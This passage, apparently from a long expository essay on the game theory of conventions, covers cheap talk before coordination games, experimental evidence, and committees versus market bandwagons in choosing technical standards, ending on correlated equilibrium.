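Sugden went further and argued that a convention needn't be something everyone wants everyone to follow. Suppose two people want the same item, worth 2 to each. If both are willing to share, each gets 1. If only one fights, that person gets the item and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each ends with −1. Now suppose people follow the rule "fight if you already hold the item, otherwise give way". Nobody gains by breaking it, since the holder would get less by sharing and the other person would lose by fighting. But the person without the item would rather the holder broke the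 rule, which violates Lewis's fourth condition. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf therefore drop that condition, and Vanderschraaf argues that the result is closer to what Hume meant.

Skyrms and Vanderschraaf treat conventions as correlated equilibria, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced. The players base their choices on a signal, and none of them gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. Drivers do this at traffic lights, and Sugden's rule uses possession as the signal. In the battle of the sexes, agents who both choose A when a shared coin lands heads and B when it lands tails average 2 each, compared with 3/4 each when they randomise separately. A signal can make a convention both fairer and more efficient, but the agents can still disagree about which signal to use. One that selects A nine times out of ten gives agent 1 an average of 2.8 and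 agent 2 an average of 1.2, and following it is also an equilibrium.

Both philosophers also studied how such practices could arise without discussion. In Vanderschraaf's model, players form hypotheses about how the others' choices vary with outside events, and revise them as they play. Skyrms used replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. Suppose members of two large groups meet in pairs to play the battle of the sexes, with group 1 in the role of agent 1. A member of group 1 does better with A if more than a quarter of group 2 chooses it, and a member of group 2 does better with A if more than three quarters of group 1 chooses it. If 80 per cent of group 1 and half of group 2 start with A, it spreads until everyone chooses it, but if half of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2 start with A, everyone ends up with B.

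In such a model nobody adopts a procedure, so the regress never starts. The starting proportions determine which group gets 3 and which gets 1, and neither group has any argument that its share is fair. The model also needs many encounters, and two firms that meet once have no population to learn from.

### Conventions that are unfair or wasteful

A convention can meet Lewis's conditions even if everyone would be better off with a different one. Suppose two firms use an old technical standard that is worth 1 to each, while a newer one would be worth 2 to each and a mismatch is worth 0. Each firm prefers the old standard as long as the other uses it, so the old standard meets all five conditions. The firms could move to the newer standard by talking, if they trusted each other to switch.

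Unfair conventions are harder to escape, because somebody gains from them. If both firms in the running example expect a split of 11 to 1, firm 2 does best by taking 1. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, since conforming suits both a person's own preferences and other people's. But by the same reasoning, firm 2 ought to accept 1, since refusing would leave both firms with 0. Hume saw this process in history, when a family seizes power by force, people obey out of fear, and with time they come to regard the family as their lawful rulers.

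### Unanimity and joint commitment

Contract theorists can reply that this is why agreement matters. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a hundred people who want a master have no right to choose one for ten who don't. He concluded that a majority may bind a minority only if everyone has accepted majority rule at least once. Similarly, in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, people adopt the constitution unanimously, and it can then let smaller majorities decide ordinary matters.

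Unanimity is a good candidate for a first rule. If nobody can bind anyone else, nothing happens jointly without everybody's consent, so the group doesn't have to adopt the rule before it applies. But people must already know who belongs to the group, which was part of what the delegations in Paris were fighting over. They must also have a practice of keeping agreements, or a unanimous vote would bind nobody later. On this point Rousseau's argument leads back to Hume's question about promises, where a convention has to end the regress.

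Requiring unanimity also fails to resolve the conflict between the firms. Both firms do better under either solution than at the disagreement point, so each solution would pass if it were the only proposal. Once one has passed, the other can't replace it, because one firm would lose 2 units and vote against the change. If only one proposal can be made, the firm that makes it gets its favourite solution. The firms would therefore disagree about who may propose, just as they disagreed about who should choose the solution.

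A hypothetical contract avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody has to have actually agreed to it. Rescorla (2015) mentions in *Notes to Convention* that David Gauthier read even Hume's theory of government this way. On that reading, a government is justified if people would have agreed to it. But working out which split the firms would have agreed to requires a theory of how they would have bargained, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are rival theories of this.

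Gilbert's alternative to Lewis is based on joint commitment, a form of agreement that is more basic than promising and so doesn't need an earlier promise. She objected that people could meet all of Lewis's conditions without thinking that anyone ought to conform, whereas people who share a convention can normally rebuke those who break it. She thinks they can do so because they are jointly committed. Two people who set out on a walk together, for example, have each openly shown that they are ready to commit themselves, with the other, to walking as a pair. Once this is common knowledge, they are jointly committed. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to keep it. Gilbert explains everyday agreements and conventions in the same way.

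This avoids Hume's circle, although people still need some shared way of showing that they are ready, such as a nod. It would also help the firms after they had settled on a protocol. If they were jointly committed to the Nash solution, firm 1 couldn't drop it on its own whenever the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give it a higher payoff. But a joint commitment forms only when both parties are ready to commit to the same thing, and firm 1 is ready to commit to (8, 4) and firm 2 to (6, 6).

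## Talking before playing

Firms that aren't ready to commit to the same protocol can still tell each other what they plan to do. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if they are costless, nonbinding and unverifiable, so that payoffs depend only on what the players do afterwards. Talk is an attractive answer to the regress because players can start talking without first agreeing on a procedure. An announcement only has to make one way of cooperating the other player's best reply. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two assumptions economists have sometimes made, that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and that nobody should believe talk because it is costless.

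### Why free messages can matter

Suppose only agent 1 can speak before the battle of the sexes, and it says "I will choose A". If agent 2 believes this, its best reply is A, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Agent 1 then also does best by choosing A. Such a message is self-committing, meaning a sender who is believed has a reason to do what it said. Agent 1 also has no reason to lie, because if it planned to choose B, it would want agent 2 to choose B too.

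Other games fail one of these tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to share gives the speaker no reason to share, since each user does better by withholding no matter what the other does. In the stag hunt, two players can each cooperate or play safe. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, uses a version in which each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to cooperate is self-committing here, but Robert Aumann objected that a player who plans to play safe also wants the other to cooperate, to get 8 instead of 7. Players would therefore make the same promise whichever action they planned, so the listener learns nothing from it.

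Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the players ignore whatever anyone says. It therefore works only if the players share a convention of the kind Lewis described, that people use words with their ordinary meanings and expect others to do so. This convention favours neither agent, so they have no reason to bargain over it.

### Farrell's model

If both agents can speak, each may announce its own favourite protocol. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed how far talk helps in that case. He considered firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and noted that the same analysis would apply to bargaining and to the choice of a compatibility standard.

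The agents announce their intended choices at the same time. If the announcements match, both agents play that choice. Otherwise they ignore the announcements and try again, and if the last round also fails, they play the game as if they had never spoken. Farrell assumed that the agents behave alike, because nothing about their positions determines who should give way. Both agents therefore name their own favourite with the same probability.

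Without talk, the two players are in the mixed equilibrium, where each chooses its own favourite protocol with probability 3/4. They match 37.5 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75.

Now add one round of announcements, and let q be the probability that an agent names its own favourite. An agent that does so gets 3 if the other concedes. If the other insists too, the talk fails and the agent expects 0.75. An agent that concedes gets 1 if the other insists, and expects 0.75 if the other concedes as well. The agents will randomise only if insisting and conceding are worth the same:

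0.75q + 3(1 − q) = q + 0.75(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.9, and both sides equal 0.975. The announcements match with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In the remaining 82 per cent of cases the agents fall back on the mixed equilibrium and match with probability 0.375, which adds 0.3075, so they match 48.75 per cent of the time overall.

For a longer conversation, the same equation holds with 0.75 replaced by what the agents expect from the rounds that remain:

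| Rounds of talk | Chance of naming own favourite in the first round | Match rate | Expected payoff for each agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no announcement | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 48.75% | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 49.98% | 0.9997 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 50% | approaches 1 |

Extra rounds give the agents more chances to match, but they also make failing to match in an early round matter less, so the agents insist more. The expected payoff never rises above 1, which is what an agent gets by giving in at once. If the agents always matched and took turns winning, each would average 2, so unlimited talk recovers only half the gains.

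The loss depends on how sharply the agents' preferences conflict. If a match gives a to the agent who prefers it and b to the other, each agent's payoff approaches b as the talk gets longer, while a match is worth (a + b)/2 on average. The match rate therefore approaches 2b/(a + b), which is 80 per cent for payoffs of 3 and 2, and 100 per cent only if a and b are equal. Committees that set technical standards hold long talks of this kind, with the added pressure that the market may settle on a standard before they agree.

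The model still needs some shared rules. Both agents must know that the first matching pair of announcements counts, and they must expect the same outcome if talk fails. These rules are easier to accept than one that names a winner, because they treat the agents alike. But this symmetry also makes matches rare, since it gives neither agent a reason to be the one who concedes.

### Matching in the laboratory

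The economists Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested these ideas soon afterwards. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), they compared four treatments: no messages, one player saying which action they planned to take, both players saying so at the same time, and both doing so for three rounds. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that experiments of this type repeatedly pair people anonymously and at random, and pay them according to their results. Changing partners keeps people from building a relationship, so each play is close to a single encounter.

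The table sets the results beside what Farrell's approach predicts for payoffs of 3, 1 and 0:

| Treatment | Pairs that matched | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 48% | 37.5% |
| Both announce, one round | 55% | 48.75% |
| Both announce, three rounds | 63% | just under 50% |
| Only one announces | 95% | 100% |

The figure of 48 per cent comes from Ellingsen and Östling. Crawford, who also draws on two later papers by the same group, gives 41 per cent for play without messages. He considers the results very close to the model's predictions. They are in the right order, but three rounds of talk led to better results than the model allows for any number of rounds. The players could also stay silent, which the model doesn't allow. When both could speak, 27 per cent chose to say nothing, compared with 5 per cent when only one could.

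There is little later evidence. Ellingsen and Östling warned that the results for games of this type may look consistent only because there are so few studies. Guerci (2026), in *GT Behaviour*, describes a small experiment in which 16 pairs played once without talk and then again after both players had sent a signal. The payoffs were 36, 12 and 0, in the same proportions as 3, 1 and 0. In the first part, 75 per cent of the players chose their own favourite and 6 of the 16 pairs matched, exactly as the mixed equilibrium predicts. After the signals, 9 pairs matched. That is about what Farrell's model predicts, but with so few pairs the increase could easily be chance. Only 66 per cent of the players signalled their own favourite, compared with 90 per cent in the model. If people are generally this willing to concede, that would help to explain why talk did better in 1989 than predicted.

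Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied a version in which each player knows something about their own payoffs that the other doesn't. About 80 per cent of players reported this information truthfully, and payoffs were again higher when only one player could talk.

### Who gets to speak

Letting only one agent speak works better in the battle of the sexes because one agent has to give way, and this settles which one. Farrell also analysed this case in 1988, assuming that players believe any suggestion that everyone would have reason to follow if they believed it. Under that assumption, the speaker must get the best payoff they could reasonably hope for if it occurs in an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes that payoff is 3, and in the experiments the pairs almost always coordinated on the speaker's preferred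 outcome.

Ellingsen and Östling reach the same conclusion without assuming that players' expectations are correct. In their model, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, a level-2 player expects to face a level-1 player, and so on, and all of them tell the truth unless they would gain by lying. Without talk, a level-1 player chooses its own favourite, which is worth 1.5 against a random opponent, while the other's favourite is worth 0.5. A level-2 player expects this and gives way, a level-3 player insists, and the choices keep alternating, so two players match only if one level is odd and the other even. With talk, a level-1 listener believes the speaker and goes along, and higher-level speakers expect this. When only one player speaks, any two players at level 1 or above match on the speaker's favourite.

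Players in a stag hunt need reassurance instead, and letting both speak can work better than letting only one. Ellingsen and Östling report an experiment in which pairs reached the better outcome 91 per cent of the time if both could speak, 53 per cent if one could and never if neither could. In another experiment with slightly different payoffs, the figures were 34 per cent with two speakers and 52 per cent with one. The advantage of a second speaker in stag hunts is therefore less certain than the advantage of a single speaker in the battle of the sexes.

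One-way talk is therefore the most effective meta-protocol so far, but the agents have to decide who speaks. In the battle of the sexes, the speaker gets 3 and the listener gets 1, so the same 2 units are at stake as before. More is at stake in the running example. If only firm 1 can announce its demand, it can name 11, and firm 2 does best by taking the remaining 1. If only firm 2 can speak, it names its cap of 6 and leaves 6 for firm 1. Each firm gains 5 units by being the speaker but only 2 by getting its preferred solution, Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, so agreeing on a speaker would be harder than agreeing on a solution.

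The agents may even disagree about whether to talk. In the level-k model, a level-3 player expects its opponent to give way if nobody sends messages, which would give it a payoff of 3. If a coin flip decides who speaks, the player expects an average payoff of 2, so it would prefer that nobody spoke.

Some other feature of the situation may determine who speaks, or may coordinate the players without a message. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, let one player choose between a guaranteed payoff and playing the game. A player who turns down a sure 2 to play the battle of the sexes must be hoping for 3, so the other player could infer which outcome to expect. The researchers found only limited support for this reasoning. The option changed how people played, but part of its effect came from singling out one player. Being singled out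 may also partly explain why one-way messages work so well.

An outsider could make the announcement instead. Crawford describes an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which the players couldn't talk but heard a public suggestion that nobody had to follow. In a game with three equally good outcomes that treated the players alike, suggesting one outcome raised the match rate from 40 to 98 per cent. When the suggested outcome was unfair, only 16 per cent followed it. An outsider's suggestion might therefore help the firms only if both already thought it fair, and they disagree about what is fair.

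### What long negotiations guarantee

Farrell's agents announce actions and are always in a symmetric equilibrium. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, asked what talk guarantees in any two-player game where both players know all the payoffs. He rejected the strong forms of two common beliefs, that talk leads players to a Nash equilibrium and that this equilibrium will be Pareto-efficient, and proved weaker results.

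Rabin's first concept, negotiated equilibrium, assumes each player knows the other's strategy, including how the other will negotiate, apart from any randomising. He proved that if players with this knowledge talk for long enough, each gets at least as much as in the Pareto-efficient equilibrium it likes least. Roughly, this is because a player can always give in and propose the efficient equilibrium the other likes best, and the other accepts because it has nothing better to wait for.

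In the battle of the sexes, the worst efficient equilibrium gives an agent 1. Farrell's agents approach this payoff as their conversation grows longer, so no general result could guarantee more. In the running example, played as a demand game in whole numbers, the efficient equilibria range from (6, 6) to (12, 0). Firm 1 is therefore guaranteed 6 and firm 2 is guaranteed 0, with the other 6 units still in dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of guaranteed payoffs, here (6, 0), the Pareto meet minimum and derive a similar guarantee for programs that can renegotiate.

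Rabin's second concept, negotiated rationalizability, drops the assumption that players know each other's strategies. Each player chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, which must meet certain conditions about how people use language but may be wrong. Rabin still derives lower bounds on the payoffs players expect, but DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that players may end up with less than the Pareto meet minimum.

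For example, suppose the agents have talked without success, and each still thinks there is an even chance that the other will give way. Insisting is then worth 1.5 to each, while conceding is worth 0.5. Both insist and get 0, although each expected more than the guaranteed 1 and neither reasoned incorrectly. More talk doesn't help them if each takes the other's stubbornness for a bluff. In *Let's talk it over*, Crawford redid Farrell's and Rabin's analyses with level-k players and suggested that even their "agreements" fall short of a full meeting of minds.

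The guarantee improves if the agents negotiate over a short list. In *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin studied players who consider only a conspicuous set of equilibria and explored how this can make the outcome more efficient. If the firms considered only (8, 4) and (6, 6), firm 1 would get at least 6 by giving in and firm 2 would get at least 4. This would leave 2 units in dispute instead of 6.

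Some evidence suggests that talk alone shortens the list. According to Crawford, when Alvin Roth let people bargain freely, their expectations settled on the one or two standards of fairness they had enough shared information to apply. *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* (Costa-Gomes, 2002) adapted Rabin's model to Roth's experiments and to those on the battle of the sexes. In an earlier draft, Costa-Gomes had found that most of the results fit negotiated rationalizability if he assumed that people insist only on outcomes that are efficient and fair by some available standard. Talk can therefore narrow the firms' seven efficient whole-number splits to two, but a principle supports each of those, and each firm can keep insisting on the one it prefers.

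### Imagining the conversation

Agents who know each other's preferences might not need to talk before playing. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed in 2014 that people routinely do without such talk, through what they called virtual bargaining. Each player works out what the two of them would agree to do if they could bargain openly, and then plays its part in that agreement. Among the agreements that nobody could exploit by breaking them, the player chooses the one that maximizes the product of both players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. This is the Nash bargaining solution applied to the game.

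The philosopher Mantas Radzvilas objected in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016) that this calculation needs a single non-agreement point. A bargaining problem specifies one, but a game with several equilibria doesn't, because any of them might result if the players don't agree. Choosing the non-agreement point is then as hard as choosing the equilibrium.

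In the battle of the sexes, the bargaining result depends on what the agents assume would happen without an agreement. If both assume they would play the mixed equilibrium, each would get 0.75. The product of gains is then 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 whether they match on A or on B, so it doesn't determine which to choose. If they assume they would match on B, no agreement could make both of them better off, so the result is B, and likewise for A.

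Ties can occur even when the players agree on the non-agreement point. In a later paper, *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games*, Radzvilas describes a game whose efficient matches have payoffs of (10, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 10), while failing to agree gives (1, 1). In all three matches, the product of the players' gains over (1, 1) is 9. He argues that the players would settle on (4, 4), because a player offered 2 would lose only 1 by refusing.

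His experimental evidence comes from games in which people pick one of three options and are paid if their choices match. In one game, two options each favour one player slightly, and the third gives both players the lower of the two payoffs. The third option never has the largest Nash product, whichever mixed equilibrium the players take as the non-agreement point, yet about 90 per cent of people chose it. One explanation is that it is the only option of its kind, so people can find it without talking. But in a similar game, where the third option was the unique Nash solution, only about one in three people chose it. Misyak and Chater had offered the Nash product only as a useful starting point, so these results count against the formula more than against the idea that people imagine a bargain.

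Radzvilas's own proposal doesn't need a non-agreement point. Players first drop any outcome that is worse for both of them than some other outcome. For each remaining outcome, they count how many others each player would prefer, and they choose the outcome where the two counts are closest. If the matches have payoffs (100, 3), (60, 5), (40, 9) and (20, 1), they drop (20, 1) and choose (60, 5), since each player prefers exactly one other remaining match. In the battle of the sexes, though, the rule produces a tie, because in each match one player has no better alternative and the other has one.

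## Committees and bandwagons

Firms choosing a technical standard may negotiate for years, earning nothing from the standard in the meantime, whereas talking does not reduce payoffs in Farrell's model. Any firm can also cut the talks short by launching its own product. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared committees and markets as ways to coordinate on a standard. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, a firm commits to its own standard without consulting anyone, and the firms coordinate if one moves first and the others follow, which is called a bandwagon.

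### One period of each game

Suppose two firms play the battle of the sexes with the same payoffs as before, each preferring its own standard. In each period, both firms choose at the same time whether to push their own standard or give way. Pushing means insisting in the committee and adopting in the market. Giving way means conceding in the committee and waiting in the market.

| | Firm 2 pushes | Firm 2 gives way |
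| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 pushes | Committee: try again next period. Market: 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Firm 1 gives way | 1, 3 | Try again next period |

The two games differ in one cell of the payoff matrix. If both firms insist on their own standards in a committee, they lose time, but if both adopt their own standards in a market, they are stuck with incompatible products.

Let w be what a firm expects to get if the game goes on to the next period, after subtracting the cost of the delay, and let p be the probability that each firm pushes. As in Farrell's model, the firms randomise only if pushing and giving way are worth the same:

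Committee: pw + 3(1 − p) = p + (1 − p)w, so p = (3 − w) / (4 − 2w)

Market: 3(1 − p) = p + (1 − p)w, so p = (3 − w) / (4 − w)

The committee's formula has the smaller denominator, so for the same w firms push harder in a committee, where a collision does less damage.

### Three periods with a cost of delay

Now suppose the firms have three periods, each period of delay takes 10 per cent off all payoffs, and both get 0 if they haven't matched by the end. In the last period w is 0, so both games reduce to the ordinary battle of the sexes, which is worth 0.75 to each firm. In the second period w is therefore 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the same step gives the first period. The percentages below apply if the firms reach the period without a result:

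| Period | Chance a firm insists (committee) | Match (committee) | Chance a firm adopts (market) | Match (market) | Both adopt (market) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 11% | 0.69 | 43% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.70 | 42% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 56% |

Over all three periods, firms match 56 per cent of the time in the committee and 48 per cent in the market. When they do match, it takes 2.3 periods on average in the committee and 1.1 in the market. A firm's expected payoff is 0.99 in the committee and 0.94 in the market, so the committee is better even after accounting for delay. Farrell and Saloner also found that the committee is slower but more likely to coordinate, and that it outperforms the market even when speed has value.

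With these payoffs the ranking doesn't depend on the number of periods. For the same w, a firm's payoff is higher in the committee by

w(1 − w)(3 − w) / ((4 − 2w)(4 − w)),

which is positive whenever w is between 0 and 1. If the firms had no deadline, the committee would always match eventually, after about 11 periods on average, while the market would still match only 48 per cent of the time. But neither route is worth more than 1 to a firm, the same limit as for talk in Farrell's model.

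Real markets may also be slower than this model suggests. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, point out that buyers who fear choosing the losing standard may wait until the contest is over. They cite evidence that this happened with 56K modems, where the contest ended in a compromise that combined elements of both technologies.

### Leaving both routes open

Firms in a committee can usually still act alone, and Farrell and Saloner found that allowing these unilateral moves improves the committee.

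In the example, suppose each period starts with a committee meeting, and if the meeting ends in deadlock, each firm may adopt its own standard or wait for the next period. The chance to adopt raises the value of a deadlock to each firm from w to 3/(4 − w) whenever w is below 1. In the last period, for instance, the value rises from 0 to 0.75. Each firm's expected payoff over three periods rises from 0.992 to 0.999.

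The gain is small. The firms match sooner than in the pure committee but less often, only about half the time. The first meeting produces an agreement 3 per cent of the time, because a firm that expects a chance to adopt has less reason to concede. Most of the matches come from bandwagons. If the conflict is milder, so that a firm gets 2 instead of 1 from the other's standard, the first meeting succeeds 20 per cent of the time. This fits Farrell and Saloner's finding that the combined system is more like a committee when coordination matters more relative to conflict.

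### Waiting as a test of quality

In a war of attrition, each side waits for the other to give up. In Farrell and Saloner's version, both firms know all the payoffs, so a coin toss would accomplish the same thing faster.

But one standard may be better than the other, and a coin toss doesn't favor the better one. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009, final version 2012) asked whether waiting does. In their model, each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. If the firms adopt a proposal of quality q, its sponsor gets Wq and the other firm gets Lq, where W is larger than L. The firms can't pay each other or compromise, so the argument ends only when one concedes.

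A firm that concedes gets a payoff that depends on the quality of its rival's proposal, not its own. A firm that wins gets more if its own proposal is good. Firms with better proposals therefore hold out longer, and in the symmetric equilibrium the better proposal always wins, but only after a delay that depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, v = (W − L)/L. If W and L are equal, v is 0 and the firms could settle at once by telling each other truthfully how good their proposals are.

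For illustration, suppose each quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Their formula then implies that when the weaker proposal has quality q, a fraction (1 − q²)^v of the payoffs is left after the delay. With payoffs of 3 and 1, v is 2, so 92 per cent is left if q is 0.2, but only 13 per cent if q is 0.8. The delay is worst when both proposals are good, which is when the choice between them matters least.

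A third party who knows nothing about the proposals can improve on this by letting the firms argue for a while and then picking one at random. It is best to step in when the average quality of the remaining proposals is only 1 + v times the lowest. With v = 2, this happens when the lowest quality is 0.2 and the average is 0.6. A firm whose proposal has quality 0.2 then gets 0.6 whether it wins or concedes. Firms with worse proposals prefer to concede before the deadline, and those with better ones prefer to wait for the draw, so expecting the intervention doesn't disrupt the earlier part of the contest.

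The following figures give the average quality of the adopted standard after discounting for delay. Choosing the better proposal immediately would give 0.67.

| Rule | v = 1 (payoffs 2 and 1) | v = 2 (payoffs 3 and 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argue until one side concedes | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Choose at random immediately | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Argue, then a neutral party chooses | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Arguing to the end is better than a random choice when vested interest is weak, but worse when it is strong. Having the neutral party step in is better than either, and it should do so earlier as vested interest grows. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that the neutral party could be a government agency with a deadline, a committee member with a tie-breaking vote, or a large customer.

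Making delay more expensive doesn't help in this model. If waiting costs twice as much per month, the firms concede twice as fast and lose the same share of the payoffs. Meeting more often is unlikely to help much either, because the firms use delay to show how long they are willing to wait. Rules that require the winner to license its patents on reasonable terms do help, since they reduce the winner's payoff W and probably raise the loser's payoff L.

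The screening result holds only if quality alone makes a firm patient. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have any standard at all, so the process may favour large firms' proposals instead of good ones.

The firms may also disagree about the rule. Before they know how good their proposals are, they will often favour a random choice at a set time, but once they know, the firm with the better proposal wants a longer contest. They can therefore agree on the neutral party more easily behind a veil of uncertainty, as with the constitutional rules that Buchanan and Tullock discussed.

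The war of attrition often has a second kind of equilibrium, in which one firm never concedes and the other concedes immediately. This avoids delay, but it requires both firms to expect the same one to concede. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have been the firm expected not to concede in computing, and AT&T in American telecommunications.

### Delay in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets many of the internet's standards and publishes its working documents. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), an earlier version of a 2012 paper, uses IETF records from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was becoming a business, to measure how much conflicts of interest slow committees down.

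Simcoe measured the commercial interest in each committee by the share of participants from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A busier or more complicated committee might be slow for other reasons, so he also needed to know how long it would have taken without a conflict. As a control group, he used documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. They go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but there is little to fight over.

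Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the control group. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an added delay of about 234 days, or nearly eight months, for a typical standard. The effect grew over the period and was larger for standards close to end-user applications, where the technology was changing faster. Proposals by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, and Simcoe reads this as a sign that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions.

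The control group makes it unlikely that general congestion explains the result, but it doesn't rule out that commercial interest flowed towards standards that were harder to design rather than harder to agree on. Not all delay is wasteful. In Simcoe's model, which replaces the war of attrition with bargaining, proposals improve while the committee deliberates, and members can buy off opposition with concessions such as cheaper licences. The committee takes too long only if its members want different outcomes and concessions are costly.

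### When a committee holds together

A committee is a meta-protocol, so the regress argument applies to it. Farrell and Saloner write in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* that a commitment not to adopt without agreement helps protect the committee from incompatible choices. But the firms first have to accept that commitment, and either can start a bandwagon without the other's consent.

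Accepting a committee is the easier part if the firms are in the same position. In the three-period example, each expects 0.99 from a committee and 0.94 from a market. They agree on the procedure even though they disagree on the standard, because neither procedure determines in advance whose standard wins. But a firm that is ready to launch before its rival can get 3 by moving immediately, so it has no reason to join a committee worth about 1.

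Keeping the commitment is harder. Suppose a firm that adopts alone gets a if the other follows and 0 if it doesn't, while the committee is worth about b, the payoff from conceding. If the firm thinks the chance of being followed is s, it stays in the committee only if

s × a < b.

In the battle of the sexes, s must be below 1/3. This condition is hard to meet, because a firm that sees its rival make an irrevocable choice does best to follow. The committee survives if something makes following unlikely or leading unattractive, such as a serious risk that both firms will adopt at once, customers who wait for the committee's endorsement, or a penalty for breaking ranks. Standards organisations usually have no enforcement power, according to Farrell and Simcoe, so they rely mostly on customers waiting for their endorsement.

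*A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards* (Delaney and Driouchi, 2024) gives another reason to stay. In its model, a firm can't recover the cost of adopting a standard, and demand for the product is uncertain. Early on, leading can be worth less than following, so the firms talk about who will lead later. Once one firm values leading as much as following, that firm moves alone. The paper's example is Amazon, which had the Kindle on the market three years before Apple introduced the iPad.

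They conclude that it makes little sense to ask which route is better overall, because each suits a different moment and, in equilibrium, both give a firm the value of conceding. The running example supports this if its rounds are short. Suppose the two firms are choosing between the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of (8, 4) and the Nash split of (6, 6), and that delay reduces payoffs by 10 per cent a year. Firm 1 gets 6 by conceding, so it loses 0.6 by waiting a year, and it gains 2 if firm 2 gives way. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when firm 2 concedes at a rate of 0.3 a year. By the same reasoning, firm 2 is indifferent when firm 1 concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year. At these rates the committee takes two years on average and adopts firm 1's solution 60 per cent of the time. Delay destroys a sixth of the 12 units, which leaves the firms with expected payoffs of 6 and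 4, the same as they would get by conceding at once.

In the market, when each round immediately follows the last, firm 1 adopts its solution with probability 1/3 per round and firm 2 with probability 1/4. The game ends in a clash one time in six, and the firms again expect 6 and 4. Both mechanisms lose 2 units, the committee through delay and the market through clashes. The advantage Farrell and Saloner find for the committee depends on firms losing something between attempts, and it shrinks as the attempts get closer together.

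The conflict in the running example is mild, so this committee is more stable than the one in the battle of the sexes. Firm 1 stays as long as it thinks the chance of being followed is below 3/4, and firm 2 as long as it thinks the chance is below 2/3. A quicker committee would be even more stable. If the firms tossed a coin at the first meeting to choose the protocol, their expected payoffs would be 7 and 5, and the limits would rise to 7/8 and 5/6.

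Firms can also disagree about which committee to use. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which sponsors take their technology to the friendliest organisation that can still persuade users to adopt it. The backers of Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two rival video disc formats, each set up their own forum, and film studios helped decide the contest. Firms backing rival standards for ultra-wideband wireless networks did share a committee, but each faction also had its own consortium, and the committee disbanded after three years without choosing a standard.

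## Lotteries and shared randomness

A random draw can settle a dispute even if neither side changes its mind. Suppose the firms in the running example toss a fair coin, with heads for the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of (8, 4) and tails for the Nash split of (6, 6). Before the toss, firm 1 expects 7 and firm 2 expects 5, each 1 unit more than it would get by conceding. The payoffs still add up to 12, whereas the firms would lose 2 units by arguing in a committee or racing in the market.

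### Correlated equilibrium

The loser of the toss gets the split it argued against, so the coin helps only if it is in both firms' interest to follow it. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, studied when players will follow signals of this kind. In the standard formulation, which Forges and Ray (2024) set out in a review that borrows Aumann's title, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random. Everyone knows the probabilities, and the mediator tells each player only that player's own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Write p(a, c) for the probability that the mediator tells player 1 to play a and player 2 to play c, and u₁ for player 1's payoff. For every action a that player 1 may hear and every alternative b, the condition is

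Σ p(a, c) u₁(a, c) ≥ Σ p(a, c) u₁(b, c),

where both sums run over player 2's actions c. Player 2 has to meet the same condition.

In the demand game, the rule is that firm 1 asks for 8 and firm 2 asks for 4 if the coin lands heads, and both ask for 6 if it lands tails. Both pairs of demands are Nash equilibria, so neither firm gains by breaking the rule alone. The same is true of any public draw between Nash equilibria.

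Private signals can do more, as one of Aumann's own examples shows:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

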